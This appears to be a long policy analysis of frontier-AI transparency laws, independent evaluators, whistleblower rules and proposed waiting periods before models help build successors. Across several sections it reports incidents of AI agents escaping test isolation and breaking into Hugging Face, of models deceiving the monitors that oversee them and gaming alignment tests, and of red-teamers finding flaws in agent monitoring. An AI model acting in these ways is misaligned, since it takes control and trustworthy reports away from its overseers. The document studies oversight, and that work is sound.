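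| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations in training | Same | Strictest duties presumed to apply above 10^25 operations; regulators can add other models |
| Companies with the most duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Any provider of a covered model |
| Published | Safety framework; report on each new model by its release | Much the same | Summary of training data; under the Code, summaries of safety documents where needed to assess or reduce risks |
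| For officials only | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | Incident reports to a new state office | Full safety frameworks, model reports and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on the harm |
| Internal use | Framework must cover it; summaries about every three months | Closely follows California | Partly covered, and the limits are disputed |
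| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An operation is a single calculation, and 10^26 is a hundred trillion trillion of them. The American laws focus on catastrophic risks, which SB 53 defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Companies that exceed the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million have lighter duties.

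SB 53 goes beyond the companies' voluntary practice by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Previously, a company that ignored its own policy could expect only criticism, but now California's attorney general can seek a fine. This partly answers the complaint that the frameworks aren't binding. The possibility of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

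For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million in the EU and $1 million in California. Such a company takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so bad publicity or a lawsuit may deter it more than California's fine does.

### The unpublished American framework

The federal government has no equivalent law. In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to draw up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, under which companies could give the government access up to 30 days before release. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the models' hacking abilities. The White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

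In September, organisations from the left and the right wrote a letter asking for the release of the White House framework for testing AI models and objecting to the lack of accountability over such an important technology. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) first reported the letter, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) confirmed that month that the framework was still unpublished.

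Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, requested records on the White House's framework for reviewing AI before release in August under the Freedom of Information Act, and then sued. The government released 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) writes in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". On 30 October officials refused to release anything more. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that they withheld 30 records totalling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says that officials refused despite a September agreement with the non-profit.

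The exemptions officials claimed for the framework cover classified information, information that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents. Some secrecy may be sensible, since details of a hacking test could help attackers or let a company train its model to pass. But Protect Democracy had also asked which "trusted partners" took part and what legal authority the government was relying on, and those answers would be of little use to a hacker.

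Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours large companies, because they have read the rules while most open-source developers were left out of the preview. The secrecy also limits how much the framework can help anyone else. Officials might learn of a dangerous ability a month before release and warn banks and hospitals, but outsiders don't know whether anyone is required to give that warning.

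### Why most reports arrive late

These laws require developers to publish reports when they release a model. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after its staff began using the model. A law that requires a report by the day of release would have allowed the same delay. If Anthropic had never released the model, SB 53 would not have required a public report on it.

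California's summaries of the risks from internal use could reach officials sooner, but they are due only about every three months, so a model's period of internal use can begin and end between two deadlines. If that period lasts 42 days and its start is unrelated to the reporting schedule, the chance that it includes a deadline is 42/91, or about 46%. A developer can also set a different reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing, and it can summarise only assessments it has already done. The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, not to the hospitals and software makers that might need to prepare.

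The EU requires notice earliest in a model's development. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, and it may know this before training ends. But the notice covers the model's training compute, which is only a rough guide to what the model will be able to do.

### Incidents the rules miss

In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not apply to OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the gap a mistake. The gap probably comes from the law's definition of a critical safety incident. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, but the break-in injured nobody. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially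 greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it.

A broader definition would not have been enough by itself. In July, OpenAI told the public a day after tracing the attack to its own agents, two weeks before a 15-day deadline would have expired. But one of its teams had seen the first signs in late May. If those signs had been reportable, the report would have been due in California by mid-June, about four weeks before the agents got inside Hugging Face, and in New York, which allows 72 hours, around the start of June.

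What a company has to report matters more for early warning than how quickly it has to report it. If companies must report only injuries or large losses, officials learn of a problem after it has done harm. A rule covering near misses, such as an agent escaping its test environment without damaging anything, would produce many more reports, most of them about trivial events. Officials would need enough expertise to spot the important ones, which OpenAI's own leaders failed to do.

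*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November 2026 study of SB 53, reaches a similar conclusion after the law's first year. It recommends that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and it lists how incident reports are sorted among the decisions that will shape the system for years. It also calls for stronger evaluation of companies' claims and preparation for recursive self-improvement. It still considers the law a "critical first step", because lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early or leave the public exposed if they wait, and evidence from companies is supposed to ease that dilemma.

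The study is well informed but not entirely detached. One of its writers has since joined the California office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, who sat on the study's advisory group, now works at OpenAI.

### Models below the threshold

Lawmakers chose training compute as a threshold because a company can measure it before anyone knows what the model can do. The threshold works less well as training becomes more efficient. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) described the concern that such rules could miss smaller models that reach worrying capabilities through better training methods.

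In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. If California counts operations in the same way, SB 53 did not require a report on most of those models. Anthropic publishes system cards anyway, but the law was meant to ensure disclosure without relying on a company's goodwill.

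The EU's threshold is ten times lower and so covers more models, but the same trend will make it less effective. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years and drop below the EU threshold soon afterwards. EU regulators can add individual models that fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but the legislature would have to adopt it.

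Lowering the threshold would make the rule cover more models that pose no unusual danger. Basing the rule on tested abilities would fit its purpose better, but developers would then have to test a model to find out whether the law requires them to test it. This burden seems tolerable for the largest companies, which already run such tests.

### The EU's research exemption

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, so that scientists are not bound by rules written for products. But the incidents of 2026 happened during training and testing, and The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption covers such tests.

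The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its tests to be isolated, but its agents ended up on another company's computers, and it is unclear whether the intention or the outcome should count. The Act's preamble also excludes some models that a company uses purely for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that this exclusion covers a model that only helps to build its successor.

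*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examined arguments for and against covering internal use in 2025, before any of these break-ins. The case for a narrow reading of the exemption has become stronger since then, because a laboratory experiment that attacks outsiders can harm them just as a product can. Until the Commission or a court settles the question, it is less certain that Europe's strictest duties apply to unreleased models, which outsiders know least about, than to models the public can already use.

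### Whether disclosure is enough

Amodei supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and the similar law in Illinois, but in June 2026 he argued that such laws no longer went far enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the risks would appear, so detailed rules might have produced pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. He saw transparency as a way to collect evidence first and write precise rules later, and he thought Mythos Preview's hacking ability had now supplied that evidence.

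He proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block or reverse a model's release if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would have to report incidents in these areas promptly and protect their model weights from theft.

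The evidence that convinced Amodei came from a model made by his own company, Anthropic, which announced it voluntarily. This weakens the case that transparency laws have already worked, but it strengthens his main argument. California can fine a developer that fails to disclose a danger, but SB 53 gives it no power to stop a developer from releasing a model after disclosing the danger. The law helps provide early warning of a problem, but it doesn't ensure that anyone can correct it. EU regulators, by contrast, can restrict a model's sale.

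Others had made this criticism before the incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) quotes the expert report that inspired the Californian law as saying that "Transparency alone is insufficient". John Bailey takes a more favourable view in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calling mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The two positions are compatible and differ mostly over how soon the next step should come.

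Opponents of regulation worry about the burden. Fortune (2026) reports that David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, dismissed Amodei's idea as "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long waits for approval and an advantage for China, which would not adopt the same rules. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would lock in its own dominance.

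These objections apply mainly to approval before release. A company can publish a report without permission, and the heaviest duties in California and New York fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, most of which already produced such reports. The burden on readers may be the more serious problem. The August risk report that Mowshowitz read was 186 pages long, almost all of it new, and few people outside the companies have the time and expertise to read that much every few months.

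Another complaint is that the reports are performative, making companies appear accountable without telling outsiders what they need to know. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that this could happen even at an honest company, because the science of how people might lose control of AI is too young for companies to make standard claims that others can confirm or refute. A model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to game them, so a developer can report every result accurately and still leave readers with a false picture.

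Cotra concludes that companies should publish more of the underlying evidence, because nobody can develop safety standards from private judgements. Reports with raw results, methods and examples of failures would let outsiders form their own view. The Transparency Index found that companies published few of these details in 2025, and neither American law sets detailed requirements for them.

Governor Newsom has begun to move beyond SB 53. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes an order of 18 September that asked state agencies for proposals on mandatory independent checks, emergency shutdown and broader incident reporting. Two months later, Newsom announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Californian laws usually take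 effect in the January after they pass, so a bill passed in 2027 would not bind anyone until 2028 unless lawmakers used an emergency procedure.

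## Outside evaluators and employees who raise concerns

California can fine a company that hides a danger, but somebody has to discover the omission first, which is hard to do from a published report. An employee or an outside evaluator working inside the company might discover it, because both can see models and records that the public can't. But both depend on the company, which can deny an evaluator access or fire an employee.

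### What each can see and say

| Who gives the warning | What they can see | Whom they may tell | How the company can limit the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of company documents | The private version of a report, including whatever the company chose to put in it | The company and, if it agrees, the public | Redact or veto the review |
| Embedded evaluator | Records, systems and staff, with access similar to an employee's | The company, and the public within agreed terms | Redact findings or end the access |
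| Government tester | The models a company submits | Officials, and sometimes the public | Not submit a model |
| Current employee | Whatever the job involves | Managers, and officials where the law protects this | Discipline, dismissal or a lawsuit |
| Former employee | Nothing new | Anyone, except about confidential matters | Enforce the terms of the contract |

An employee may come across a problem that no evaluator would think to ask about, as one OpenAI team did in late May 2026 when it saw agents reaching the internet. An embedded evaluator needs time to learn how a company's systems work, but has less to lose by reporting an unwelcome finding if someone other than the company pays their salary.

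### The first embedded evaluators

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei called on every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have. He committed Anthropic to doing so even if its rivals did not. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks.

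White reports in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that Altman called this "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would do the same. By November, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also proposed including them in future AI legislation.

Amodei had named METR as an example of a suitable evaluator, and METR carried out a high-access assessment of Anthropic in October. At OpenAI, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors the company's own agents for misalignment. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. A METR employee had done similar work at Anthropic in March, months before Amodei's promise, and also found new vulnerabilities. The public therefore learned of weaknesses in the monitoring that both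 companies need to catch the next agent that escapes.

Preparing evidence for an outsider can also reveal a problem, even before the outsider reads it. Anthropic found the three Claude break-ins it disclosed in July by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests. In August, while it was still collecting transcripts for METR to read, the company noticed some that the search had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

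The White House took up a looser version of the idea on 29 September, when Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and adds that the White House was considering making the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." An external audit can involve much less than embedded evaluation, since an auditor may visit once and read only what the company has prepared.

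### The dispute over what evaluators can publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, however, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals.

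One of these people described two precautions under discussion. Employees might observe the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might be barred from working at another at the same time.

The ban on working at two companies at once is a normal way to protect secrets, but few people can do this work, and the ban would make it harder to compare companies. Observation could do more damage, because an employee can't tell an evaluator about a problem in confidence with a colleague in the room.

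The companies' fear of leaks is reasonable. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models in one and probed METR's public-facing systems in the other. METR believed they got no sensitive information, but an evaluator with employee-like access to several companies would be a more attractive target.

Another person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that companies' most valuable secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, how quickly AI is improving a company's research bears directly on how soon recursive self-improvement might begin, but competitors could also use that information to learn which methods are worth copying.

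According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic had acknowledged that it approves reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI was defending cuts that protect confidential information. Both positions are hard to reconcile with a plain reading of September's promises. Cuts would be easier to accept if the evaluator were free to say what kind of information was removed.

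### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review of Anthropic shows what an outsider can learn from a company's private documents alone. Anthropic had published a risk report on 14 August, covering its models up to 15 July. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" and disclosed an unreleased model called Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR considered whether the "low" estimate was right.

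In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities that they could use covertly. It expected little harm from the misalignment it knew about and thought it very unlikely that it had missed severe, widespread misalignment. Even if it had, it thought its safeguards were somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and didn't have the access promised to embedded evaluators. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

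METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the assessment would have detected a higher risk.

METR's reason for agreeing matters as much as its agreement, because if the risk is low due to the model's limited ability, it will rise with each stronger model unless the safeguards improve too.

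Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version, and these led METR to think that one of those safeguards, the company's monitoring, was weaker than the published evidence suggested. A careful member of the public would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, and couldn't have known this until METR pointed it out.

METR had reached a similarly mixed verdict in May. Anthropic had argued in its February report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, citing a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and coarse questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report alone. It agreed only because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise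 the public report in response.

### More access and more redactions

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The assessment was based on much closer access to the company, including extensive private data. The terms were also clearer than before. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material.

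METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic used its right to remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

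This partly settles the dispute Reuters described, at least between METR and Anthropic. Readers know that evidence is missing and roughly what it concerned. They still have to trust METR's interpretation, and METR admits that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible meanings.

Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, argued in September that evaluators should publish as much evidence as possible so that outsiders can judge the evaluators too. Otherwise, she said, a company could hire a friendly evaluator and nobody would notice. She accepted that redactions would make complete openness impossible. METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to her ideal, in her view, but the November assessment fell well short because of what Anthropic removed.

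In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public first learned of this important judgement about 16 weeks after 15 July, the date to which it applied.

### Who chooses the evaluators

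Some critics don't think METR can be independent of Anthropic. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands, and METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Gyges adds that Anthropic can remove METR whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to a government supervisor.

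Money is a less clear-cut problem. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access and tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. In August METR announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need the companies' cash. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding to a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main donors have invested in Anthropic, had funded that programme.

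Gyges goes too far in suggesting that the arrangement looks like an attempt to sabotage oversight. METR has since called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said that Anthropic's models may have crossed a warning threshold, which a reviewer beholden to the company would be unlikely to do. But the objection about authority is sound. METR can't order Anthropic to stop training a model, and it wrote in an older statement that it had not intended to claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

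The objection about staff is also sound. After the fourth break-in, Anthropic's search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review. If all 35 METR employees each read one a minute for eight hours a day, they would need about 550 working days. Anthropic instead had a version of Claude check the transcripts for misconduct by Claude. Anyone who checks an AI company's records on this scale will have to rely on AI.

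Even a competent and honest evaluator's reviews can mislead the public if the company decides which ones to publish. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious fault, and that the evaluator would detect it 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The table shows how likely the model is to have the fault if the public sees a favourable review.

| How the favourable review came about | Remaining chance of a serious fault |
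|---|---|
| The company hired one good reviewer | 5% |
| It hired three good reviewers, working independently, and published only a favourable review | 11% |
| It hired one weak reviewer, who detects 30% of such faults | 15% |

Readers can allow for this only if they know how many reviews a company commissioned and how good the reviewers were. Requiring companies to disclose every review they commission, including those they block, would help readers learn the number. Publishing the evidence, as Cotra recommends, would help them judge the reviewers.

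Companies choose their evaluators and can avoid some of them. White reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had publicly reported an incident during its testing of the earlier Mythos 5. Anthropic may have had other reasons, but a company that can skip an evaluator after an embarrassing report has some influence over every evaluator that wants to be invited back.

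People also disagree about who would be a better choice of evaluator. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long been concerned about AI. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026), a letter backed by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton set conditions for embedding evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

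Government evaluators would be harder for a company to dismiss, but they answer to politicians. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre were informally reporting to a White House office in November, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A White House that wants AI companies to press ahead may not welcome findings that would slow them down.

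### The right to warn

Employees had asked for protection long before the companies agreed to embedded evaluators. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, signed an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about the risks of their systems but had little obligation to share it. They said ordinary whistleblower laws were not enough, because those laws focus on illegal conduct and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

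The signatories asked companies to make four commitments:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees had already earned.
- They would give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- They would let employees discuss risks publicly, as long as they protected trade secrets.
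- They would not retaliate against employees who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

The last commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could be wrong about the danger or could reveal something useful to attackers. But without it, a company could silence a justified warning by classifying the evidence as confidential. The anonymous channel would be less risky for everyone, if whoever received the report could understand it and act on it.

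The request about criticism was a response to an OpenAI practice that the news site Vox revealed in May 2024. The company had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares, and released most former employees from the promise.

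Before the disclosure, people might have taken the silence of former employees as a sign that they had seen nothing alarming at OpenAI. The disclosure contained nothing about a dangerous model, but it showed that their silence could have another explanation.

### Legal protection for employees

California's SB 53 turned some of the letter's requests into law. Since January 2026, developers of the largest models may not punish certain employees for warning the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company who can investigate the danger. They also can't use contracts to prevent these warnings. The largest companies must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports and give each employee who makes one monthly updates on what they are doing about it.

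The protection covers only employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who found a problem by accident might not qualify. The employee must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The protection doesn't cover telling a journalist.

The events at OpenAI in May show how hard this test could be to meet. A safety employee who saw agents using an unauthorised channel would have had to connect this to a disaster large enough to count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. Few people would have been confident of that connection before the attack on Hugging Face. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but it mainly protects reports of illegal conduct.

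New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower provision, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It can protect contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects people who go to the press if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger. This protection is closer to the letter's fourth request than anything in SB 53, but it applies only to people who report a breach of the law.

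### The resignations of 2026

Resigning is the one form of warning that an employer can't prevent. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned over the danger of uncontrollable AI. White quotes his warning that "by the end of next year things could be out of control already." According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026), he also said that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

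Coxon's warning gave the public an insider's forecast, which is harder to check than an account of a particular failure. It did draw attention, and the newsletter describes a surge of public interest in AI risk. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, though he was speaking for himself and thought current models were low-risk. His estimate shows that Coxon's worry was not confined to people who had left.

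Amodei published his call to slow down soon after the resignation became public. But he cited recursive self-improvement and the attack on Hugging Face as his reasons, so the timing is weak evidence that Coxon influenced the promise of embedded evaluators.

By early October David Robinson had also resigned from OpenAI, where he had led the writing of its safety reports. Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026) reports that he called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary. Robinson's criticism is more informative because in that job he knew better than almost anyone how OpenAI decided what to tell the public. It is a good reason to read the company's system cards more cautiously, but readers can't tell from a judgement about culture which claims to doubt.

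An embedded evaluator could investigate such a complaint by comparing a system card with the test results behind it. Someone who has resigned can't do this, because they lose access to the records when they leave. They also stop seeing new models. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, after Robinson had left, so he could not judge from inside the company whether its safety report was any better.

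## Proposals to tie further development to public access

An evaluator or employee who finds a danger in an unreleased model can't stop the company from using that model to build the next one. California's officials can't either, once the company has disclosed the risk. Some people therefore want to limit what companies may do with their best models until outsiders have had a chance to examine them. Their proposals range from a few months of public use to opening almost all frontier research to the world.

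### Amodei's waiting period

Much of the recent debate responds to the second pacing essay that Amodei published on 30 November 2026. One of its five principles for legislation is a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models would build their successors without human involvement or understanding. Companies have used AI for smaller tasks in AI development for years, such as writing code to filter training data, so Amodei needed to define where the limit would begin.

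He proposed requiring a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, quote him describing the waiting period as "a control rod" for the loop in which AI speeds up AI research.

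Anthropic is trying a shorter wait on its own. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Häggström (2026), quotes the commitment from Amodei's essay. Anthropic will not use a new model for research meant to make later models more capable during "the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier", though it can still test the model and study its safety. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) also reports a 14-day wait and says it could get longer.

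A wait delays the next model by less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose research runs at speed a with the old model and at speed b with the new one. During a wait of L days the company does aL units of work when it could have done bL, and it later makes up the difference at speed b. The next model therefore arrives late by:

L × (1 − a/b)

If the new model would make research 25% faster, a 60-day wait sets research back 12 days. If it would double the speed, the wait sets research back 30 days. For Anthropic's 14-day trial, the figures are about three days and seven days. The wait recurs with each new model, so the delays add up over several generations.

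Gould and Bostock simulated this in more detail and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the risk.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. He estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. His estimates don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's, because both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. Lifland also assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement from January 2027, which he called generous. If a company could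 argue that most of its updates weren't "significantly" more capable, the delay would be shorter.

By Häggström's rougher calculation, six generations of models with a 14-day wait each would give humanity 84 more days, even if no research happened during the waits. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do, and he criticises Amodei for making the longer wait depend on a rule that binds competitors too.

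Amodei's waiting period gives outsiders time, but however long it lasts, it does not give them anything to examine. His other principles would partly make up for this by providing for embedded evaluators and public disclosure of serious incidents. Even so, a company could wait the full 90 days without letting any member of the public use the model.

### Patel's amendment

Two days later, Patel proposed an amendment under which no model could help build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. He wants the rule to bind the whole AI industry. He expects it to alert the public and governments to what AI can do, weaken race dynamics, keep the leading company from gaining extreme power, and help developers improve alignment by trial and error.

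The duty would apply when a company wanted to use a new model to develop a better one. A company could keep a model private forever if it never used the model for that purpose. Outsiders would receive ordinary access to a hosted service, so they could study the model's answers but not its weights or training.

About a week earlier, Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* had suggested a simpler rule, that companies use only publicly released models for their own research. Brinton used a METR chart to estimate that between late February and late September 2026, Anthropic's internal models were on average about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index called AECI. The rule would therefore have made Anthropic's researchers work with weaker models for much of that time. But it has no waiting period, so a company could release a model and use it to develop the successor the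 same day.

The table compares the rules for a model that finishes training on day 0 and needs 60 days of work before release.

| Rule | Earliest day the model can help build its successor | Public use by then |
|---|---|---|
| None | Day 0 | None |
| Anthropic's 14-day trial | Day 14 | None |
| Brinton's rule | Day 60 | Just beginning |
| Amodei's proposed law | Day 60 to 90 | Up to 30 days, but none required |
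| Patel's amendment | Day 150 | 90 days |

Patel's rule would also reverse a company's incentive to keep its best models to itself. He cites a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which estimates that Anthropic's own staff and systems now account for about a third of all Claude use, up from less than 10% in the first half of 2026. A company that depends on its models this much would want to start the 90 days as soon as possible. But it would also have a reason to rush its safeguards, because every week spent on a better filter for bioweapons requests would delay its research by a week.

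*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. Under Patel's rule, the 90 days for those models would not start until the pause ended, so none of them could help build a successor before then. But Anthropic's own trial lets a new model start doing so after two weeks, even if the public can't use it yet.

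### Whether public safety is a subset of research safety

Patel's amendment depends on his claim that the problems of public release are a subset of those a company must solve before a model builds its successor. This would be strictly true only if every serious problem in the middle column of the table below were also serious in the right-hand column.

| Problem | With public users | With the model doing AI research |
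|---|---|---|
| A user persuades the model to help make a weapon | Serious | Smaller, because the company can vet its staff |
| The model flatters a vulnerable person or encourages a delusion | Serious | Minor |
| The model deceives the systems that monitor it | Serious | More serious |
| The model breaks out of its isolated environment | Serious | More serious |
| The model corrupts its successor's training data | Rarely possible | Serious |

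The first two rows are exceptions. Suppose a filter blocks 99.99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. If the public makes a million attempts, 100 will succeed. If a few hundred vetted employees use the same model behind the same filter, perhaps nobody will try. The model could then be too dangerous to sell but acceptable, in this respect, for use inside the company.

Patel answers that poor safeguards against misuse are evidence of poor safeguards in general. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping someone make a bioweapon, he sees no reason to trust them to detect a group of agents poisoning the next model's training data. He also points out that the next model will be able to do everything the current one can and more, so a failure during research is worse than one in public.

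The inference about monitors is only partly right. A company's monitors could be good at detecting dangerous biology in conversations but bad at detecting sabotage in code. The company could also have people check every important change that agents make to a training run, which it could never do for billions of public conversations. But Patel is right where the same weakness affects both settings, as with the deceptive models that employees described to Mills.

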